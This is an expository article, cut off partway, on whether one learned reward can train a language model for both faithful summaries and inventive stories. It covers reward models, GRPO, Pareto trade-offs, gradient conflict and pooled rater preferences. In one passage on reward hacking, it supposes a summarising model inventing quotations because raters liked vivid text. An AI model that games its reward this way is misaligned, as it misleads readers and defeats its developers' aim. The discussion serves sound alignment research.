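# Conflicting quality criteria in summarisation and open-ended generation, and the limits of a single reward

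## Summaries, stories and how a model is rewarded for them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of writing which words tend to follow which, and it produces text a word or part of a word at a time. People use the same model for both summarisation and open-ended generation. Summarisation means giving the essential content of a document in fewer words. Open-ended generation covers stories, essays, conversation and any other writing for which many different outputs are acceptable. The model has to invent material to write a story, but it should add nothing to the source when it summarises.

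This matters because developers usually apply reinforcement learning after a model's initial training on text. The model writes outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Whether one reward can guide both summaries and stories depends on what counts as good in each and on what exactly that reward is.

### One notice, three requests

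Take an invented notice of four sentences:

> Aldermere Town Council will meet in the library at 7 pm on Tuesday. Councillors will vote on closing Mill Lane to cars on market days. Eleven traders have written to object. Residents may speak for up to three minutes each.

Suppose a user asks a model for a summary of the notice, a short story based on it, and a lively item for the town newsletter, and all three outputs quote a trader named Ruth Pell saying, "Close the lane and you close my bakery." The notice does not mention her. The quotation is a fairly serious error in the summary, because readers would believe that a real trader had said it. It improves the story by putting a person into a dry dispute. The newsletter item is harder to judge. The quotation makes it lively, as the user asked, but newsletter readers generally expect the people quoted to be real.

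Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) wrote in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text", while summarisation has to stay true to its source. They also recognised cases like the newsletter, noting that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game that isn't in the match record. They saw no consensus on whether a summary may contain true statements that its source lacks, but they favoured allowing such statements where they improve the summary. By that standard, the newsletter item could include a true remark about the age of Aldermere's market, but not Ruth Pell. Their results still give some reason for caution, because when models summarised BBC articles in one sentence, over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. That figure is dated, since those models were far weaker than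 current ones, but the question of what to permit is still open.

Tolerance for invention also varies among tasks that have a source. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) described it as very low in summarisation and higher in open-ended conversation, where users want a partner that is engaging as well as faithful.

### What counts as good

Most of the criteria that researchers apply to summaries and stories have short definitions, and the council notice can illustrate all of them.

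| Criterion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The source supports everything in the output. | "The council meets on Tuesday" is faithful to the notice. |
| Hallucination | The output contains a statement that the source does not support or, where there is no source, a false statement. | Ruth Pell's remark is a hallucination in the summary. |
| Factuality | What the output says is true of the world, with or without a source. | If the notice misprinted the day, a summary with "Tuesday" would be faithful but not factual. |
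| Relevance | The summary contains the important content of the source and little else. | A summary with the three-minute limit but without the vote has poor relevance. |
| Fluency | Each sentence is grammatical and reads naturally. | "Council vote will Mill Lane on" is not fluent. |
| Coherence | The sentences form an ordered, connected whole. | A summary that opens with the objections and only later mentions the closure is hard to follow. |
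| Logical consistency | The text does not contradict itself. | A story fails if Ruth Pell owns a bakery on its first page and has never owned a shop on its last. |
| Abstractiveness | The summary rephrases its source instead of copying it. | "Drivers may lose Mill Lane on market days" is more abstractive than the notice's own second sentence. |

Summaries can contain two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as "Wednesday" would in a summary of the notice. An extrinsic hallucination, such as the mention of Ruth Pell, adds something the source neither supports nor rules out. Faithfulness and factuality need separate names because extrinsic additions can be true. However, Ji and colleagues point out that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact and so use "factuality" to mean faithfulness.

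The word "consistency" is more confusing because it means different things in work on summaries and work on stories. In papers on summarisation it usually means faithfulness to the source. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of rated news summaries, defined it as "the factual alignment between the summary and the summarized source", and the scoring instructions in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) still use the same wording. In work on stories, it means that the text does not contradict itself. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation, defines it as logical agreement with the preceding part of the story.

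*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the consistency errors in long machine-written stories into five groups: timeline and plot, characterisation, world-building, factual detail, and narrative style. One world-building error is a lady in Victorian London pulling out an iPhone. Even the "factual" errors are conflicts within the story rather than with the real world, such as a hospital patient who is Michael Johnson in the records and Robert Wilson on the identity card. A story about Ruth Pell can therefore be consistent in the story researchers' sense but fail in the summarisation researchers' sense, and a finding that a training method "improves consistency" means little unless we know which sense is meant.

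Relevance and coherence also change meaning between summaries and stories, though less drastically. Relevance in a summary means selecting the right content from the source, while in a story it usually means fitting the prompt. In story research, coherence typically includes both logical consistency and narrative flow, according to *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a paper on automatic text evaluation.

There is no agreed list of what makes a story good beyond relevance and coherence. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) proposed adding four criteria: empathy (how well readers understand the characters' emotions), surprise (chiefly at the ending), engagement, and complexity. However, *OpeNLGauge* treats complexity as a feature that some audiences want and others do not, and *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* counts empathy, surprise and interest among the criteria most open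 to personal taste. That survey also notes that researchers only occasionally check stories for hallucination, because story-writing is a creative task. It gives an exception for stories written to accompany pictures. If a picture shows a woman playing with her dog, the story can say that she is proud of the dog, but not that they are playing frisbee when no frisbee is in view. As with the newsletter item, some embellishment is welcome and some is not.

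A single summary can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Fabbri and colleagues had three experts score summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, faithfulness (their "consistency"), fluency and relevance. One summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, reported that the incident "was caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for faithfulness and 1.7 for fluency. Another summary of the same article read smoothly but said the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and it scored 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for faithfulness. Paid workers recruited online hardly distinguished the two, giving them 3.2 and 3.4 for faithfulness. Because these examples were hand-picked, they do not show how often the criteria diverge. They illustrate how a rater's overall impression, which the usual training method collects, can hide which criterion a text has failed.

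### From comparisons to a reward

For some tasks, a program can check the output directly, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. No such check exists for a story, and a summary is difficult to check completely. Developers have therefore relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which derives the reward from people's preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied this method to Reddit posts. People chose the better of two summaries of a post, and a separate model learned to predict their choices. The summarising model was then trained to write summaries that the predicting model scored more highly.

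The second model is the reward model. In the usual design, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, it is itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a text into one number. It reads the user's prompt $x$ and an output $y$ together and returns a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each item has a positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. With strengths written as $e^{r}$, the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ becomes

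$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimise the average of

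$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the output that the person chose and $y_r$ the one that the person rejected. A confident mistake is expensive. If the chosen output leads by two points the loss is about 0.13, and if it trails by two points the loss is about 2.13.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Since people normally compare outputs for the same prompt, a reward model could add five points to every summary and none to any story and still fit the comparisons equally well. A summary and a story that both score 3 may therefore not be equally good.

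The last step trains the language model itself. Written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the model is a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt, and training seeks the distribution that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward over a set of prompts $D$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the trained model's outputs. An output that has become ten times as probable contributes a log ratio of about 2.3, which is multiplied by $\beta$ and subtracted from the reward. The larger $\beta$ is,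 the closer the model stays to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the less it can change to raise its reward.

The penalty goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). It is intended to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. If raters happened to like vivid quotations, for example, a summarising model might learn to invent them. The penalty limits such a habit only by limiting how much the model changes overall. As Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Perfect Blend*, it does not correct the faulty score.

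Several algorithms can carry out this optimisation. Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs an additional network to estimate how well the model should expect to do on a prompt. GRPO replaces that network with a comparison: the model writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, each receives a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of output $i$ is

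$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four newsletter items receive rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

Subtracting the mean removes any bonus that the reward model gives to a whole type of task, so each summary is compared only with other summaries of the same document. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 1.9, 2, 2 and 2.1 would produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, even though the reward model scored the first four items almost equally. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division for this reason, though doing so weakens the signal from hard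 prompts on which only a few attempts succeed. With either version, updates from summaries and stories change the same underlying model, so training on one task can interfere with the other.

### What "a single reward" can mean

Objections to training a model on "a single reward" may have quite different targets. The phrase has at least these meanings:

- One criterion for every task. The reward might be the share of statements in the output that the source supports, whatever the user requested.
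- One fixed weighted sum. Several scores, such as faithfulness and liveliness, each receive a weight, and the weights stay the same for every task: $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$.
- One learned scorer. A reward model reads the prompt and the output together and returns one number, so its standard of judgement may change with the request.

The first doesn't suit the council example. Rewarding only faithfulness would penalise the story for the line that makes it effective, while rewarding only liveliness would encourage that same line in the summary.

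A fixed weighted sum can fail in the same way. Suppose a plain text about the meeting scores 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.2 for liveliness, and a version with Ruth Pell scores 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, the version with Ruth Pell wins by 0.75 to 0.60. If faithfulness carries 80% of the weight, the plain text wins by 0.84 to 0.72. The two tie when faithfulness carries two thirds of the weight. No fixed weights can favour the plain text for the summary and the version with Ruth Pell for the story, because the calculation doesn't include the request.

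Xu and colleagues argue that a reward weighted 90% towards helpfulness and 10% towards harmlessness may work well for innocent requests but still lead to risky answers to dangerous ones. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, likewise objects that fixed weights assume one correct trade-off when different uses need different ones.

Neither argument settles the question for a learned scorer. The Bradley-Terry formula allows $r(x,y)$ to rank the plain text higher when $x$ is a request for a summary and lower when $x$ is a request for a story. It returns one number each time, but the priorities behind that number can vary with the request. Evidence against a single criterion or a fixed sum is therefore not necessarily evidence against a single reward model. The boundary is blurred, since a weighted sum can also adapt to the task if its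 separate scores depend on the request. The important distinction is therefore whether changing the request can change the ranking, not whether the reward is a weighted sum or a learned score.

A learned scorer could do this, but actual ones may not. They have to learn the difference from the comparisons in their training data, and they have failures of their own. Some conflicts also remain even when the scorer reads the request. Making the newsletter item livelier may make it less faithful, and a low score does not show whether the item was dull or untrue. Theorists describe such trade-offs with a Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no criterion can improve without another getting worse.

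The evidence on these questions comes from mathematical results, human ratings, tests of reward models, training experiments, laboratory reports, and observation of released models. A drop in the quality of a released model's prose may have a different cause from the problem described by a theorem about weighted sums, so it is best to consider each kind of evidence separately, starting with the theory.

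## Theory: what is lost when several criteria become one number

### A balanced draft that no weights select

Suppose a model writes three drafts of the newsletter item about the Aldermere council meeting. Draft A restates the notice, Draft B is full of invented vivid detail, and Draft C adds some vivid detail but loses some accuracy. Raters score each draft from 0 to 1 for faithfulness and for richness, meaning the amount of vivid detail.

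| Draft | Faithfulness | Richness | Equal-weight sum | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All three drafts are on the Pareto front, because switching between any two of them improves one criterion and worsens the other. A draft that scored 0.5 on both criteria would not be on the front, because C beats it on both.

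An editor who wanted a balanced item would probably choose C, but a weighted sum never does. With weight $w$ on faithfulness and $1-w$ on richness, the rewards are

$$R_A = 0.2 + 0.8w, \qquad R_B = 1 - 0.8w, \qquad R_C = 0.55.$$

A and B tie at 0.6 when $w$ is one half. Any other weight raises one of them above 0.6, so the better of the two always beats C.

A graph with one criterion on each axis shows why. The straight line from A to B passes through (0.6, 0.6), and C lies below it, in a dent in the front. As *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains, choosing the best output under fixed weights amounts to sliding a straight edge across the graph until it touches the outermost point, and a straight edge cannot touch the bottom of a dent. If C had scored 0.65 on both criteria, it would have been beyond the line and won for any $w$ between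 about 0.44 and 0.56. Whether a weighted sum can find the balanced output therefore depends on the shape of the front, not just on whether the criteria conflict.

Judging each output by the lower of its two scores does pick C. This is a simple case of Tchebycheff scoring, in which the developer sets an ideal value for each criterion, multiplies each shortfall from the ideal by a weight, and judges the output by its largest weighted shortfall. With an ideal of 1.0 and equal weights, A and B each fall short by 0.8 and C by only 0.45. In the small simulated environments of *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the method found several solutions in the dents that weighted sums missed, but it did not recover the whole front. The method also offers less when the criteria hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used it to improve the software that surrounds an AI agent, and on one benchmark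 a single design was best on both objectives.

The lower of two scores is still one number, so the example counts against adding scores together and not against scalar rewards in general.

A model can also balance the criteria on average by writing A half the time and B half the time. It then averages 0.6 on each criterion and beats C on both. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proposes randomisation as a remedy for weighted sums' failure to find some solutions. Training maximises an average over many outputs, so it does not penalise the alternation. Readers may be less satisfied, because each of them gets either a dull text or an unreliable one. Using the lower of the two scores prevents this only if the developer takes it for each output before averaging, which gives the alternating model 0.2. If the developer averages each criterion first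 and then takes the lower average, the model gets 0.6 and beats C again.

Because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a weighted sum would make the balanced draft, C, rarer without eliminating it. The distribution that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, C's probability relative to A's falls to about 61% of its original value, since $e^{-0.05/0.1} \approx 0.61$.

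### Why separate prompts need not compete

The three drafts all answer one request, whereas a summary and a story answer different requests. The training objective is an average over prompts, and the reward and penalty for each prompt depend only on what the model does with that prompt. If the model can adjust its behaviour on every prompt independently, the best policy overall is the best policy for each prompt, however common or rare that prompt is in the training data. The model can then write Draft A when a user asks for a summary and Draft B when a user asks for a story, without trading off one task against the other.

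This argument is strong, but it holds only if the reward takes the request as input, the task can be identified from the request, the model has enough capacity, and training finds the solution. It also doesn't help with the newsletter item, where a single request calls for both faithfulness and richness.

Hu and colleagues work out the capacity condition exactly for a simple network, in which a shared layer reduces each input to $q$ numbers and each of $k$ tasks makes its own prediction from those numbers. If $q$ is at least $k$, every task can reach its lowest possible error at once, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights lead to it. If $q$ is smaller than $k$, the tasks compete for the shared layer. For three tasks and a single shared number, the achievable results form four curved surfaces. In the paper's plotted example, the best balanced result lies in a valley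 where three of these surfaces meet, and no weighted sum can reach it.

Hu and colleagues note that the front also shrinks to a point for more general networks if they are wide enough. *Small Towers Make Big Differences* (2020) similarly reports that large models with some parameters reserved for each task can reach zero training error on all tasks. Today's language models are vastly larger than the networks in these analyses, so they very likely have the capacity to treat a summary request and a story request differently. However, these results concern the fit to training examples. They do not guarantee that a model will tell the tasks apart on new prompts, or that training will find parameters that let it do so.

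### When shared parameters pull in two directions

A language model uses the same parameters to write summaries and stories, and training changes these parameters in small steps. The gradient of a task's reward is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that reward fastest. Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients for summaries and stories. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_j$ changes the summary reward by about $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$, so if this product is negative, the step that improves the stories lowers the summary reward.

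Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a way to reduce the damage, called projecting conflicting gradients, or PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j \qquad \text{if } g_i \cdot g_j < 0,$$

and does the same to $g_j$, using the original $g_i$. It leaves gradients that agree unchanged.

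Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a summary gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a story gradient of $(-2, 1)$. Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. Adding them gives $(-1, 1)$, and a small step in that direction raises the story reward at a rate of 3 but lowers the summary reward at a rate of 1. PCGrad changes the gradients to $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0, 1)$, which add up to $(0.2, 1.4)$. A small step in this new direction raises both rewards, the summary reward at a rate of 0.2 and the story reward at a rate of 1, down from 3.

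Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients cause harm when one is much larger than the other and the reward surface curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than expected from the gradients. Conflict alone is not necessarily harmful, because the plain sum of the gradients is still the correct direction for improving the total.

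If two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad's projection reduces both to zero and training stops. This also happens at a genuine trade-off on the Pareto front, where any gain for one task makes the other worse. PCGrad can therefore avoid needless damage on the way to the front, but it provides no way to choose the best point on it. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that the method has no clear objective at each step. It adds that PCGrad relies in practice on projecting in a random order, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient is not always right.

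Such methods may also not be necessary. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that simply adding the tasks' losses, with the usual techniques for stabilising training, matched or beat more complex methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that in convex problems, where the front has no dents, a weighted sum can reach any point on the front, given the right weights for that point.

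Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and general chat. The mathematics reward was for correct answers, while a reward model scored the chat responses, which included creative writing. The gradients often conflicted, and models trained on both tasks did worse than the best specialists. Even a model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat did worse than one trained on mathematics alone. PCGrad raised the average benchmark score from 40.4 to 44.2 for one model and from 25.9 to 30.1 for the other. Applying it separately to each component of the network gave 44.9 and 30.2. Gains on the creative-writing benchmark were less consistent. The first model scored 40.7 with plain mixing, 40.2 with PCGrad and 44.2 with the component-by-component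 version, while the second model's score barely changed.

Cai and colleagues also found interference when they trained models on mathematics and chat one after the other. Training on mathematics tended to make a model's word choices less varied, while training on chat made them more varied. When the first model trained on mathematics before chat, it ended up 9.6 points worse at chat than if it had trained on chat alone. In the opposite order, it was only 1.3 points worse at mathematics than if it had trained on mathematics alone. Summaries and stories also call for different amounts of variety, so training on both may cause similar interference.

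Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code, and compared the total change each task made to its parameters. With reinforcement learning, the changes were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.00001, so they hardly interfered. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, the changes overlapped heavily. Training on the four tasks in sequence raised average performance by 24.9% with reinforcement learning and lowered it by 23.1% with fine-tuning. They attribute the difference partly to GRPO, in which the advantages within a group add up to zero, so any gradient shared by all the group's outputs cancels out. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning causes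 less conflict between tasks than supervised fine-tuning.

These findings are compatible, because reinforcement learning can interfere less than fine-tuning and still interfere. Zhu and colleagues compared the results of separate training runs on subjects with checkable answers, whereas Cai and colleagues measured gradients during joint training and included open-ended chat. Cai and colleagues' setting is closer to a model that has to write both summaries and stories, although neither team tested that pair. Other researchers have used PCGrad within a single task, to train a summariser on several criteria.

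### Wrong rewards and unclear requests

Some apparent conflicts between tasks come from flawed human ratings rather than from gradients or capacity. For example, a model trained on both stories and summaries may invent quotations in its summaries because raters liked vivid summaries and did not check them against the source. In that case, better comparisons of summaries would solve the problem without any change to the training on stories.

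Unclear requests are harder to handle. Suppose users type "Write something about the council meeting", and 70% of them want a summary while 30% want a story. The model receives the same prompt from both groups, so it cannot treat them differently. If the reward is faithfulness for the first group and richness for the second, Draft A scores 0.76 on average, C scores 0.55 and B scores 0.44. A is the best single draft, but it scores only 0.2 on richness, which the second group wanted. The average reward is again a fixed weighted sum, with the weights set by how common each intention is. The model could avoid this by asking users what they want, if the reward allows for such an answer.

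### What happens when comparisons are pooled

A similar problem can arise before the language model's training begins. Raters may compare texts on different criteria, and the developer may pool their choices without recording which criterion each rater used. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. The term covers anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, including the rater's identity, instructions and purpose.

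They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then ranks outputs by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. Here, the Borda count of output $a$ is the average probability that it wins a comparison:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outputs and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the outputs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score. Real training only approximates these conditions.

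A Borda count records how often an output wins but not by how much. Suppose raters compare two newsletter items, one plain and one fabricated. Sixty percent judge by richness and score the fabricated item 0.6 and the plain one 0.5. The other 40% judge by faithfulness and score the fabricated item 0.2 and the plain one 1.0. The plain item has the higher average score, 0.70 to 0.44. But the fabricated item wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher.

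The ranking also depends on which other outputs are in the pool. If half the raters judge Drafts A, B and C by faithfulness and half by richness, every pair splits the raters evenly, so the three drafts receive equal scores. Now suppose the pool also includes Draft D, which scores 0.5 on both criteria. D is worse than C on both, so C beats it every time, while A and B each beat it only half the time. Adding D therefore moves C into first place. Under a weighted sum, adding D would not change the order of A, B and C, because each draft is scored independently. Pooling can therefore favour a balanced text that a weighted sum would reject, but only if the raters happen to see other outputs that raise its score.

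Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average score of each output from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also found that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, the reward model will usually rank the outputs correctly. Differences in criteria do not fit that case well, because they systematically favour some outputs.

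They tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on the pooled data, then had each model score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the pooled model for 25.1%. On helpfulness, the pooled model matched raters' judgments 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model, which is no better than chance.

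The proposed improvement is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that raters used different standards. When responses were judged by the low end of the range, one version of the model scored the harmful response higher for only 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Using the low end resembles taking the lower of two scores, but nobody has to record which criterion each rater used.

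It can still be reasonable to train one reward model on both summaries and stories. If raters judge summaries by faithfulness and stories by richness, the criterion can be inferred from the request, so it is not hidden context. The Borda problem arises when raters apply different standards to the same request, as they easily might with the newsletter item.

### Can one number express any goal?

A broader dispute is whether a single number is sufficient even in principle. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities could arise from maximising reward. They treated reward as a single number, or scalar, and held that it could represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that an agent with several conflicting goals should receive a separate reward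 for each.

One of their objections is that weighted sums miss solutions in the dents of the Pareto front, as with Draft C. Another concerns lexicographic goals, such as an editor's rule to always prefer the more faithful text and consider richness only to break ties. No scalar reward can represent this rule if both scores vary continuously. Each level of faithfulness would need its own interval of reward values to fit the differences in richness, and there are more levels than there can be separate intervals on the number line. In practice, though, scores come in steps. If faithfulness moves in steps of 0.01 and richness runs from 0 to 1, then multiplying faithfulness by any number above 100 before adding richness gives the right order.

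Their third objection is more practical. An agent that receives separate rewards can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has only seen the total cannot recover the parts.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly which goals a scalar can express. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

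- Completeness: any two options can be ranked, or are equally good.
- Transitivity: if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option falls between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
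- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event.

The last axiom matters when the reward can depend only on the most recent step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that such a reward cannot express some tasks. This limit matters less for summaries and stories, because a reward model normally takes the whole text as input. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the entire history.

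Independence is more of a problem. Suppose a developer wants the richest possible newsletter items with an average faithfulness of at least 0.6. Always writing Draft B breaks this rule, while always writing Draft A satisfies it but gives a richness of only 0.2. Alternating between them also satisfies it and gives an average richness of 0.6, so the developer prefers alternating to either draft alone. No fixed rewards for the two drafts can produce this preference, because the expected reward from alternating is their average and cannot exceed both. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages can violate independence and continuity.

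The difficulty disappears if each text must meet the constraint separately. A gated reward, which counts richness only when a text reaches the required faithfulness, can express that goal with one number. Newsletter readers arguably need this per-text constraint, since a faithful item last week does not make up for an invented quotation this week.

Completeness raises a more philosophical issue. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject the idea that some values are incomparable or have no common measure. An editor may feel that no amount of charm can be weighed against a false quotation. But the model still has to produce one text, and if the developer refuses to rank the options, something else will determine which one it produces.

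So Vamplew and colleagues are right that a scalar cannot express every goal. But many goals involving several criteria do satisfy the axioms, including some that no weighted sum of those criteria can express. Most developers still use a scalar. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists the usual ways of producing one, including fixed weights, weights that change during training, Tchebycheff scoring, and normalising each reward separately before adding them.

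### Does creativity require hallucination?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that creativity and factuality are fundamentally at odds in language models. If so, a model that writes better stories would have to make more errors elsewhere, regardless of how developers designed its reward. They express the idea as a budget:

$$\text{accuracy} + \alpha \cdot \text{creativity} = \kappa,$$

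where $\alpha$ is a positive weight and $\kappa$ is the model's total capacity. It follows that any gain in creativity reduces accuracy. But Mohsin and colleagues assume the budget and do not derive it, so the trade-off is built in from the start. Replacing the equals sign with "at most" would already allow a model below its limit to improve on both. Even at the limit, a larger or better-trained model could have a higher $\kappa$.

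Their more concrete argument concerns temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. The model gives every possible next word a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If one word scores two points higher than another, it is about 7 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, about 55 times as likely at 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at 2. High temperatures make the writing more varied, but they also produce unlikely words more often, some of which introduce errors. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that no single configuration is best for every task.

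That is plausible if the model's probabilities are equally spread out for every task, but they need not be. At the same temperature, a model might assign 99% probability to "Tuesday" as the day of the meeting when summarising the council notice, and divide its probability evenly among a hundred names for the baker when writing a story. Mohsin and colleagues recognise that uncertainty can come from ignorance or from having many acceptable continuations, and they accept that variety does no harm in the second case. They object that models have no explicit mechanism for telling the two apart. However, the request often indicates which case applies, and a model can learn to use that information.

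Mohsin and colleagues also describe an argument that improvisation requires hallucination, because a model restricted to patterns in its training data could never produce anything new. This argument does not distinguish new wording from unsupported claims. "Drivers may lose Mill Lane on market days" may be a sentence nobody has written before, but the notice supports it. Inventions in a story also do not mislead a reader who asked for fiction. They say that whether such an output counts as creative or hallucinatory depends on the task.

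The same work contains proofs that hallucination is inevitable, but these establish something different. One takes any list of models that a computer could generate and constructs a set of correct answers on which every model in the list makes at least one mistake. This rules out a model that is right about everything, but still allows faithful summaries, where the model is given the source. For example, a program that copies the first sentence of the notice never adds anything to it, though its summaries are poor.

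The budget therefore does not constrain a model that can identify the task from the prompt. Accuracy in summaries and creativity in stories are needed on different prompts, so improving one need not harm the other unless limits in capacity or training prevent it. The budget argument is stronger for the newsletter item, because the same sentence has to be both lively and true. Even there, a writer can often find a striking detail in the source, and the trade-off is unavoidable only when the source has no more such details.

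## Human ratings and text measurements: where the criteria diverge

Theory shows what a single reward loses when criteria conflict, but not how often they conflict in real texts. To find out, researchers have asked people to score the same text on several criteria, and have measured properties such as how many of a summary's words come from its source. Most of the evidence concerns summaries, because raters can check a summary against its source but have no equivalent text for checking a story.

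### Faithful summaries are usually fluent and relevant too

Fabbri and colleagues collected expert ratings for summaries of 100 news articles, produced by systems from 2017 to 2019. In the published averages for 17 systems, those that score high on one of the four criteria tend to score high on the others, which suggests that the criteria are not generally in conflict. The table gives the correlations between these averages, where 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfect straight line and −1 means that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises.

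| Correlation of faithfulness with | All 17 systems | Without the two least faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Relevance | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.58 |

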